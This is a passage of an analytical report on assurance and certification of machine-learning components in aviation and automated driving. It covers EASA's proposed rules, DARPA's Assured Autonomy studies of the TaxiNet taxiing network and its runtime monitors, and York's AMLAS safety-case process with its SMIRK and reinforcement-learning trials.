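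EASA proposed its first rules for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out general specifications, acceptable means of compliance, and guidance. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, built with supervised learning (from labelled examples) or unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data).

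Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal would require organisations to define each system's operational domain and ensure that their data accurately represents it. They would also have to keep their data sets independent, measure performance in service and look for deviations. The proposal would therefore require representative data, but MLEAP's tools could not measure representativeness directly.

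EASA manages the remaining uncertainty partly by restricting what it will approve. It told Halldale that the framework "deliberately sets boundaries", at first limiting how critical an AI system can be and ruling out learning during operation. Because the network doesn't change in service, its test results continue to apply. Limiting criticality reduces the harm if those results were misleading, and keeping a person in charge gives someone a chance to notice the problem.

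These precautions are reasonable, but they are not answers from research. EASA had said in its leaflet that MLEAP would ease some of the limits on safety-critical uses. Almost 18 months after the final report, the proposed rules still included a limit on criticality. The 2024 concept paper had ruled out constituents with items at level A or B. The research therefore gave the developer of a landing system whose failure could be catastrophic a clearer process, but no route to approval.

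The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they process inputs and reach decisions. A tighter generalisation bound would not meet this objection, because it limits how often a network is wrong but does not explain any particular answer. EASA asks for both statistical evidence and explanations suited to the user, but the association's standard, read strictly, would exclude most image networks however well they performed in tests.

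In an overview for a September 2026 conference, EASA wrote that MLEAP had addressed practical methods for generalisation, completeness and robustness, and called these topics central to making AI assurance practicable. The overview does not name any method that EASA now accepts because of the project. MLEAP tried methods on realistic use cases, which is the second stage of evidence, and EASA used some preliminary findings in drafting its guidance. The W-shaped process went further, from a published idea in March 2020 to the centre of official guidance in December 2021. It was easier to adopt because it organises evidence and does not have to prove anything about a network.

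Applicants sought certification before the research was finished. In its May 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for an individual product. Europe's approach was therefore closer to the FAA's than the usual contrast between "standards first" and "applications first" suggests. Both agencies were negotiating evidence project by project, although EASA started from a much longer list of objectives.

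EASA proposed a third concept paper on 3 June 2026, although the earlier questions remain open. EASA says the paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning makes the assumption behind the test-set calculation harder to satisfy because the system's actions affect which situations it encounters next.

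The draft may also let some applicants provide less evidence. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post by mefby, says that a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be among the most catastrophic. The post also describes "shadow operations", which would let developers gather real-world data on a system. If the final paper keeps these ideas, EASA will rely partly on evidence from use to fill gaps that its research programme left.

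EASA extended the three-month comment period on NPA 2025-07 by a month, to 10 March 2026. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Its September overview lists the first proposal and the draft concept paper, but not final rules or the second proposal.

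## Whether DARPA's Assured Autonomy program produced evidence for assurance cases

Unlike EASA, DARPA did not have to write rules. If naming a gap can direct research, the effect should be visible in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, because DARPA named the gaps, chose the researchers and paid them.

### The plan and its targets

The four technical areas of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program covered verification, monitoring, safety cases and test vehicles. The safety cases were to be dynamic, meaning a computer could re-evaluate them while a vehicle was operating. The companies that supplied the vehicles would also set problems for the other participants. The plan allowed 18 months for the first phase and 15 months for each of the other two.

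According to HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, DARPA received 34 bids before it awarded Vanderbilt University a contract worth up to $7.2 million in April 2018.

Neema's 2017 briefing included these targets for illustration:

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system verified | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
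| Computing overhead of monitors | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

A dimension is one of the quantities describing the system's state, such as its speed. Neema asked bidders to propose their own measures along these lines, so the table is a better guide to DARPA's ambitions than to what any team promised.

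Each item of conditional evidence depends on at least one assumption that has to be monitored. DARPA wanted software to re-check these assumptions during a mission, because nobody could re-check a thousand of them by hand.

### A safety case that changes on the runway

The best-documented test problem came from Boeing, which wanted to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its nose and the line. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer.

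Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built part of a dynamic assurance case for this task with money from the program. Their claim was that the aircraft would stay within 2 metres of the line. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before the aircraft moves, the safety case relies on test results for the network. These count only if the camera's images resemble the ones from development.
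2. During taxiing, a small probability model combines the network's estimates with the output of a detector for unusual images. It calculates how likely the aircraft is to be within the limit now and over the next two seconds.
3. With familiar images, the probability stays high. It was about 95% in one simulated scenario.
4. If the detector reports an unusual image, the condition has failed. The model gives the image less weight, and its probabilities spread out across the runway.
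5. Once the probability of being more than 2 metres off reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The system uses the result to choose whether to continue, slow down or stop.

This can work much better than relying on the network's own estimates. In one simulated test, Asaadi and colleagues ran a network trained in clear weather under an overcast midday sky. When the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line, the network's estimates showed this error only 1% of the time. The probability model caught 99% of these cases, but it gave false alarms in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit.

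However, the 30% threshold alone might let an aircraft carry on taxiing when its position was completely unknown. The model divides the width of the runway into nine intervals, two of which lie beyond the 2-metre limits. When its inputs are unlike the data used to build it, the model falls back on a uniform distribution, which Asaadi and colleagues count as an advantage. If that means equal probabilities for the nine intervals, the probability of being outside the limits is two in nine, or 22%, which is below the threshold. The choice of command also took account of how likely the aircraft was to leave the runway, which may have covered this case.

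Only the probability attached to one claim changes during the run. The argument around it stays the same. Asaadi and colleagues thought that people should revise the argument between missions, but left that to future work. Three years later, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, still listed updating the safety case as current work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) says traditional approaches often keep evidence from development separate from evidence gathered in operation, the separation DARPA had set out to end.

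### Finding TaxiNet's failures

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team from the University of California, Berkeley, looked for conditions in which TaxiNet failed. The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test scenarios and searches for ones that break a requirement. Boeing did not at first tell the team which images it had used for training, so they could not target known weaknesses.

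They ran about 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to get within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there. It did this in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

In the recorded runs, TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where a second runway crossed the first and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. When they repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, so the fault lay in the network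 and not the controller.

Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from a wider range of conditions. The best version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still could not handle the intersection.

These findings are useful to a safety case because aircraft will encounter shadows and crossing runways. They also show how a gap in the training data can be found. But the search covered only the conditions that the researchers chose to vary, and the simulator also had limits. For example, it seemed to draw rain only when the rain setting reached about 25%, so the tests could not include drizzle.

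### Limiting the harm from a bad estimate

Collins Aerospace took a different approach to the same aircraft. Its engineers could not show that the network was free of unintended behaviour, so they designed a system that would stay safe if the network misbehaved. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three independent ways of estimating the aircraft's distance from the line:

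- GPS, which is the preferred source
- conventional image processing that looks for the painted line, for use when GPS is missing or less accurate
- inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movement from its last good position when neither of the others is available.

Selector software picks the estimate with the highest confidence and passes it to a contingency manager, which commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to recover, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera's images resemble the training data, and its output helps determine when the aircraft can return to normal speed. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software matched them.

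To test the design, the engineers deliberately used two badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but does not say how many runs there were.

With this design, the safety case depends much less on the learned component. That is good engineering, but most of the evidence now concerns GPS, conventional software and brakes, which leaves the gap in evidence about the network. Cofer also asked whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can on a runway with a painted line and a GPS signal, but a car that has to detect pedestrians has no comparable signal giving their positions.

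The teams also tried their methods on a small test aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the system detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the system stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. DARPA doesn't give the number of trials, failures or false alarms. Neema's example of an unmanned ship had put physical tests in the third phase, so testing on a real aircraft at the end of the first was quick progress. But Neema said important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for deployment.

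### From the network's errors to the aircraft's path

An error in one image may not matter if the next estimate corrects it. The safety case depends on how often errors combine to take the aircraft off the taxiway. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) found a way to calculate this without analysing every neuron or pixel.

Researchers ran a 24-layer version of TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted how often it mistook one position or angle for another. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, for example, the network was right 67.5% of the time and reported that the aircraft pointed left 30.4% of the time. These frequencies replaced the camera and the network in a simplified model of the aircraft, the controller and the taxiway. Software could then calculate the probability that the aircraft would go more than 8 metres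 from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

The published frequencies and rules are enough to follow one path by hand:

1. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The network's errors give the controller a 27% chance of ordering an unnecessary right turn.
2. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. In this position, the chance of a second right turn is 3.7%.
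3. In this coarse model, a second right turn takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

That is very high for two control steps, though it applies to an experimental network and a model with only three possible headings.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a runtime monitor that rejects an image when it detects a pattern of neuron activity that tends to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the images, and among these the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% on heading and from 62% to 66% on position. By the same hand calculation, the probability of two wrong right turns falls to about 0.4%, so a modest gain in accuracy can make the aircraft noticeably safer.

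The analysis assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change, two of the things a safety case most needs to establish. It also assumes that whether the monitor rejects one image is independent of whether it rejected the last. With 17.9% of images rejected, three rejections in a row would then happen about once in 170 attempts. On an actual taxiway, consecutive images are nearly identical, so an image spoiled by glare is likely to be followed by another. Păsăreanu and colleagues may therefore underestimate the probability of an aborted run.

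They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the software could not get beyond four steps in two hours. They say the work could help fill a gap in quantitative evaluation, for which they cite EASA's 2021 concept paper. A later paper, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), relaxes one assumption slightly by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and analysing each separately.

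### A detector for unfamiliar images

Neema had asked in the briefing for monitors that detect when incoming data drifts away from the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos built one at Vanderbilt, partly under the contract DARPA had awarded in 2018, and described it in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). The request, the contract and the result all match, which is unusually good evidence that a named gap led to a piece of research.

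Their main example is a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images. Its training images include only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In heavier rain the estimate can be wrong by 11 metres, enough to cause a collision. The detector works like this:

1. **Learn what is familiar.** The researchers train a second network on the same 8,160 images to compress each picture and reconstruct it. It should reconstruct familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly.
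2. **Set a baseline.** They run it on another 2,040 familiar images and record the reconstruction errors.
3. **Score each new image.** The detector makes ten slightly different reconstructions of the image. For each, it calculates a p-value, *p*, which is the share of baseline images with an error at least as large. A *p* of 0.01 means that only 1% of the familiar images looked as strange.
4. **Combine the scores.** The detector multiplies together terms of the form ε*p*<sup>ε−1</sup>, and averages the product over all values of ε from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.5, a *p* of 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.7, and a *p* of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Ten scores of 0.01 therefore give nearly 10 million, while ten scores of 0.5 give 0.03.
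5. **Wait for a pattern.** The detector takes the logarithm of this result for each image, subtracts a fixed allowance and adds the remainder to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. It raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The last step matters because a single strange image is not unusual. If the detector raised the alarm whenever *p* fell below 0.01, it would raise a false alarm on about 1% of images in familiar conditions, or about one every five seconds at 20 images a second. In one run, the scores dropped briefly when the second network could not reconstruct a speed limit sign, and they recovered once the car had passed it.

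Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector in 200 simulated runs, 108 with light rain and 92 in which the rain became too heavy. With the best settings, it detected the heavy rain in all 92 runs and gave no false alarms. Other settings gave at most two false alarms in the 108 light-rain runs. The average delay was just under a second, during which a car at 97 km/h travels about 25 metres.

No false alarms in 108 runs is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.8% per run, at 95% confidence. A driver whose car braked for no reason once in every 36 approaches would probably switch the system off. The rain was only a visual effect and did not make the road slippery. In a second experiment, the detector caught all 105 attacks in which lines painted on the road were meant to mislead a self-driving car. Only 69 of those attacks caused a crash, so the detector reliably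 flagged strange images but could not distinguish the dangerous ones.

### An underwater vehicle and a model car

Vanderbilt's larger project was ALC, a set of tools for designing, training, testing and monitoring a learned component. The tools record which data went into each version of a network, so an engineer can trace a test result back to the images behind it. Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* presents a safety case for an unmanned underwater vehicle built with these tools. The lowest-level claims link directly to experimental results, such as how far the vehicle strayed from its ideal path and whether the pipe it was following stayed in the camera's view. A monitor reports when the pipe leaves the view.

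The Vanderbilt team, working with Northrop Grumman and the University of Pennsylvania, tried this on a vehicle inspecting equipment on the seabed without a map. According to DARPA, the vehicle did in one mission what would normally take several, and used much less time and energy. DARPA published no figures for either, and faster inspection is a measure of performance rather than safety.

The team also worked on estimating risk during a mission. Sigdel, in *Tools for Assured Autonomy*, describes ReSonAte, which starts from a bow-tie diagram showing the causes of a dangerous event on one side and its consequences on the other. ReSonAte recalculates the probability of each consequence as the state of the vehicle and its surroundings changes. ReSonAte is closer to a working dynamic assurance case than a monitor that only raises an alarm, because it connects the monitor's output to the harm that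 might follow.

Vanderbilt used a small model car that a neural network steers directly from camera images. Software calculates every position the car could reach in the next moment, rather than checking the network itself. If any of those positions overlaps an obstacle, a simpler controller takes over. As with the Collins aircraft, this avoids having to explain the network, but it requires an accurate model of how the car moves and reliable knowledge of where the obstacles are.

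### Results against the targets

DARPA does not appear to have published final results for any of the four targets, so the only evidence is what individual teams reported.

The closed-loop analysis of TaxiNet covered one learned component and two dimensions, position and heading. Karsai reports that Vanderbilt's software verified VGG16, a very large image classifier with 138 million parameters, in under ten minutes. That proof covered only the classifier and extremely small changes to an image. Neither analysis covered a vehicle with 100 dimensions and several learned components.

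Cai and Koutsoukos timed the braking network and its detector on a desktop computer. The network took 3.9 milliseconds per image, and the detector described above took 37 milliseconds. A faster version, which scores an image by how far it lies from typical training images, took 2.2 milliseconds and was about as accurate. Those 2.2 milliseconds are 56% of the network's running time but 4% of the 50 milliseconds between images. Neema defined the 10% target as a share of the whole system's normal use of resources, so these running times are not enough to show whether either version met it.

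No one has published a count of the items of conditional evidence in any of the program's safety cases, so outsiders can't tell whether a team reached 10, let alone 1,000.

There is also no public figure for how many physical trials simulation could replace. Thousands of simulated runs can find failures that would be expensive to find with an aircraft, but they can replace physical trials only if the simulator is realistic enough. None of the main studies measured how many trials an assessor would agree to drop.

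The lack of figures gives some support to Ellis and colleagues, who doubted that the field could identify its remaining gaps without more coordination. For example, an engineer could not simply combine the results of three TaxiNet studies in one safety case, because the studies used different limits and networks. The Berkeley team tested whether the aircraft stayed within 1.5 metres of the line, Asaadi and colleagues used 2 metres, and Păsăreanu and colleagues used 8. The network had about 100 layers in one study and 24 in another. The 24-layer version had an average position error of 1.2 metres, which is well within the 8-metre limit but close to the 1.5-metre one.

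The teams did integrate some of their work. Collins wrote its safety argument in the tool Resolute and exported it to AdvoCATE, the NASA team's tool, so the two groups could at least work on one argument. Sharing an aircraft also exposed problems that separate studies would probably have missed. Even so, Ellis and colleagues were largely right. The program produced better ways to find failures and limit their effects, but no public safety case in which all this evidence supports a claim that an assessor accepted.

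### After the first contracts

HigherGov records that Vanderbilt's DARPA contract, originally due to end in April 2022, ran until August 2024, and that its maximum value rose to $9.9 million. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal offers ALC, VerifAI and several other tools for download, though a listing does not show that anyone still maintains them. NASA's *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* names Boeing and the FAA among AdvoCATE's users outside the program.

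Researchers still use TaxiNet as a test problem, much as they use ACAS Xu, but some now also address regulators' questions. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, for example, He and Schumann (2024) extended their tools to help meet EASA's objectives for centerline tracking.

Standards committees seem to have influenced the program more than it influenced them. Cofer had already served on SC-205, the committee that produced DO-178C, and the Collins architecture followed a 2017 ASTM standard for monitoring complex functions in unmanned aircraft. Collins did not list the program's monitors or verifiers among its evidence for Recommended Cruise Level.

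Boeing has come closest to putting this line of work before a regulator. It signed a contract with EASA to test future requirements on a pilot-supervised taxiing system that uses machine learning to recognise objects and markings. EASA included the system as a use case in its 2024 concept paper. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated it on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center as part of the EASA project. The system may descend from TaxiNet, though Boeing does not say so. The company and the task are the same, and Inside Defense reported in 2018 that Boeing's test vehicles for the DARPA program included a modified Cessna.

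In June 2025, Boeing (2025) described its automatic taxiing as still in development and said only that it might test the technology on a commercial jetliner.

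## Whether AMLAS redirected research at York and beyond

While DARPA's teams built safety cases for particular vehicles, the University of York published AMLAS, a general procedure for building a safety case for almost any component that learns from labelled examples. AMLAS grew out of a list of unsolved problems that York researchers had helped draw up two years earlier. It has since led to new work on how to structure safety cases, but there is little sign that it led anyone to solve the problems on the list.

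### What developers do at each stage

For the pedestrian detector, the six stages work roughly as follows:

1. Scoping: safety engineers decide what the car needs from the detector, such as identifying pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. They take the safety requirements for the whole car as given and record their correctness as an assumption.
2. Safety requirements: they turn this need into figures that a developer can test, such as an accuracy of 0.93. Experts or simulations then check that a detector with those figures would keep the car safe.
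3. Data management: the team writes requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, then collects three separate sets. Developers train on the first and test on the second. They never see the third, which should contain realistic cases that might make the detector fail, such as a car on the wrong side of an icy road in fog.
4. Model learning: developers train several networks, log the reasons for their choices and select the network that best meets the requirements on the second data set.
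5. Verification: people independent of the developers check every requirement at least once, using the third data set, formal verification or both.
6. Deployment: the team installs the detector, lists the errors it is likely to make and tests whether the car stays safe in spite of them. The car also has to monitor the assumptions in the safety case, such as daylight.

Each stage ends with a template for part of the safety argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence. A complete safety case draws on 34 items, including data sets, logs, test results and the arguments themselves.

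The templates show where evidence has to go, but the guidance rarely sets out how much is enough. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector for 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot have complete data and ask the team to explain why the missing combinations do not matter, but they give no rule for judging the explanation. For a satellite system that detects bush fires, they suggest having at least three people agree on each label, without explaining why three would be enough.

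Two claims in the verification template are especially hard to support. One is that the test equipment represents the real vehicle well enough, and the other is that the mathematical model used in a proof represents the trained network. Hawkins and colleagues leave both claims undeveloped.

### The list of open problems

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveyed methods for producing safety evidence and named 35 open challenges, of which eleven concern data, ten training, eight verification and six deployment. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which also produced AMLAS, partly funded the survey.

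The link to AMLAS is clear. Calinescu and Paterson helped to write AMLAS, and Ashmore, who worked at the British government's defence laboratory, reviewed a draft. Hawkins and colleagues took their four data properties from the survey. Many of the open challenges also reappear in AMLAS as things that developers have to demonstrate or justify:

| Stage | Open challenge in 2019 | What developers must provide under AMLAS |
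|---|---|---|
| Data management | Measuring how completely data covers the operational domain | Evidence that the data covers the stated conditions sufficiently |
| Data management | Showing that synthetic data suits the operational domain | Evidence that differences between simulation and reality are not material |
| Model learning | Choosing performance measures that reflect how the system will be used | Results on measures appropriate to the safety requirements |
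| Verification | Finding coverage measures with a sound justification | A justification that the tests cover enough of the operating environment |
| Verification | Connecting requirements to features of the model | A justification that the properties in a proof represent the safety requirement |
| Deployment | Detecting quickly that incoming data has changed | Monitoring of inputs and of the assumptions about the environment |

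In each row, a problem that had no general solution in 2019 became something that developers had to argue case by case in 2021. This is understandable, since companies were building these systems anyway, but it moved the problem from researchers to developers and assessors without making it any easier to solve.

The survey also contains a good argument for naming gaps. Ashmore and colleagues found few methods for ensuring that data is accurate, and suggested that this was because researchers so often use the same ready-made data sets. Someone who downloads labelled photographs has little reason to study how labelling goes wrong, but a safety engineer who has to defend the labels has a reason to study it.

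York gave a narrower description of the gap that AMLAS was meant to fill. In the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), Hawkins said that the team had not found a clear and detailed assurance process to accompany the development of machine learning. York had first presented AMLAS in February 2020, nine months after the survey appeared, and planned to test the published version on case studies. AMLAS supplied a process, but developers might still be unable to produce good evidence for it.

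### SMIRK, a public safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team believes was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors, who did give the team a workshop. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The team came from Swedish research institutes and engineering companies, and published the software, data and safety case.

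When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car could hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, which works much like Vanderbilt's detector for unfamiliar images, rejects anything that looks too different from the training data. The car brakes only if the detection passes both networks and some simple rules, such as one requiring pedestrians to be on the ground.

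The team limited the operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. It also narrowed York's example requirement about pose to upright people, so it could support the claim without solving the harder problem of handling other poses. That is reasonable for a demonstrator, but a production car will sometimes encounter a person who has fallen in the road.

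The team ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. It trained the detector on three figures, used two for internal tests and kept three (a child, a woman in business clothes and a male construction worker) for verification. Cubes, pyramids and other simple shapes represented objects that should not make the car brake.

Even balancing this small data set required a judgement. Children make up 12.5% of its pedestrians. People under 20 account for 12% of pedestrian deaths in Sweden but 27% of pedestrian accidents, so the data looks balanced when compared with deaths but badly unbalanced when compared with accidents. The team chose to match the deaths approximately, then added more women to reduce the risk of gender bias. Developers following AMLAS have to justify such a choice, but the guidance doesn't determine which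 comparison is right.

On the verification data, SMIRK met all four of these requirements, but only with the help of the second network:

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
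| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first three rows give shares of all images, including some with no pedestrian, so the first figure could not reach 100%.

The second network rejected all the simple shapes, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, compared with about 20 in the internal tests. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker, probably because his clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single error of this kind could stop the car from braking at all. The system can therefore meet every numerical requirement and still perform worst on people who work in the road.

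The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of conditions to cover every pair of conditions. In full simulations, the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car was travelling at 58 km/h and barely slowed before hitting a pedestrian who had started 20 metres away and run towards it. The car never braked for the simple shapes.

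SMIRK's results also cast doubt on one of York's examples for the deployment stage. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car can compensate for errors on single frames by using the majority result from several frames. If a detector is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five frames will be right 94% of the time. But SMIRK's detector, without the second network, missed 210 of about 152,000 images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about three runs of five frames would have contained two or more of them, but 201 runs did. Most of the misses seem to have involved pedestrians partly outside the picture, who tend to remain partly outside it for several frames. A developer relying on a majority vote would need evidence about how errors cluster.

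### What the SMIRK team could not show

Borg and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their evidence. Nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody adds it, so the detector encountered hardly any of the bins, signs and animals that a real camera would record. They were still unsure how to write data requirements for such images. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature. The second network was unreliable at close range, partly because the training data contained few close-ups, so the team switched it off within 10 metres.

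The team had not worked out systematically how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, and expected the data and deployment stages to change most. Liability was another obstacle. The industrial partners were so reluctant to put their names to safety claims that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, and accepted that this weakened the work.

SMIRK was a trial of AMLAS on a realistic use case, the second stage of evidence, although the conditions were far simpler than on any real road. AMLAS cannot have prompted the research behind SMIRK, since the first project in the series started in 2016 and several partners had worked on rejecting unfamiliar images since 2018. But AMLAS did shape what the team produced, since without it they would probably have built a similar detector but a different safety case.

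### Research that took its question from AMLAS

The clearest example of influence is in reinforcement learning. York designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which developers divide labelled examples into three sets. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error, so it has no labelled examples to divide. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrites the data management stage. In this version, AMLAS-RL, developers produce plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of three data sets.

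They tried AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle on no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It appeared to meet these requirements in 500 random trials. When the verification team started it close to the obstacle, it reached the goal only 57.6% of the time and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. As York intended, the independent tests found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. Under AMLAS-RL, the developers would then have to revise their plans. The next step is a trial with a physical robot.

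York also followed up AMLAS's first-stage assumption that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. It published another method, SACE, which takes engineers through eight stages to a safety case for an autonomous system and its environment. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, a safety case built with AMLAS fits inside one built with SACE. This is good evidence that a gap in one framework led to further work, although that work produced another process.

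Outside York, researchers have mostly applied AMLAS or listed its limits. Imrie and colleagues describe a 2024 safety case, built on both AMLAS and SMIRK, for a self-driving research vehicle made by Quanser. Its developers used only three of AMLAS's six stages, after they had finished the learned component. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) places AMLAS among recent methods for assuring machine learning and develops argument templates for newer driving systems that combine camera images with instructions in words. Its question came from a new kind of model rather than a particular stage of AMLAS.

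Other research on safety evidence developed alongside AMLAS. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) breaks safety targets for a whole system down into numerical requirements for its parts, which is close to what developers need in the second stage of AMLAS. But it does not include AMLAS in the safety-case research that it credits as inspiration. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), Burton defined four categories of evidence and proposed directions for research. Burton had reviewed the draft of AMLAS and later helped to write AMLAS-RL, so it is hard to separate the influence of AMLAS from that of a small group of collaborators.

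Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that developers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and that it has supported policy and industry guidance in defence, healthcare and the car industry. That would put AMLAS, though not the methods developers use to fill in the templates, in the third stage of evidence, as a process that official guidance draws on. Of all this work, only AMLAS-RL and SACE were clearly based on questions from particular stages of AMLAS. Both came from York, and neither provides a new way to measure whether data is complete.

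### Following the process with weak evidence

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that producing the evidence for AMLAS takes a lot of work, that the process is mostly manual with few supporting tools, and that it concentrates on development. The last objection is partly fair because, although AMLAS requires monitoring in operation, Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to other guidance for showing that a component stays safe in service.

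A more serious objection is that a team can complete every stage with evidence that does not support its claims. The delivery vehicle, for example, reached its goal in 60.8% of 500 random trials, which Imrie and colleagues treat as meeting the 60% requirement. With so few trials, the true rate could easily be 57%. Even if it were 60.8%, showing with 95% confidence that it exceeded 60% would take about 10,000 trials. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the evidence is an average of 15.5 steps, and many missions could exceed 20 with that average. The example was only an illustration, but Imrie and colleagues know AMLAS as well as anyone.

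York's guidance contains a partial answer. Developers have to write down their assumptions and justify their choices so that an assessor can challenge them. AMLAS has a good reason not to set a minimum accuracy, because the acceptable level of risk comes from the safety analysis of the whole system. That is a weaker reason not to set rules about evidence that would apply to any system. York could, for example, require a confidence interval for every measured rate, much as EASA asks for quantified bounds on generalisation.

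Writing everything down helps when somebody checks it. Outsiders can discover SMIRK's problem with the construction worker because the team published results for each type of pedestrian. Companies rarely publish this much detail about their products, so finding a similar weakness in a commercial system would depend on an assessor who can see the data and knows what to calculate.

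## Whether UL 4600 changed how automated vehicles are tested

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle has to cover and leaves others to find the evidence. Unlike DARPA, EASA and York, Underwriters Laboratories had no research money, so the standard's effects show whether a list of gaps can influence research without funding. UL 4600 has led some researchers to study the warning signs that a safety case no longer holds, but there is much less evidence that it changed how anyone tests a pedestrian detector.

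### A long list of things to consider

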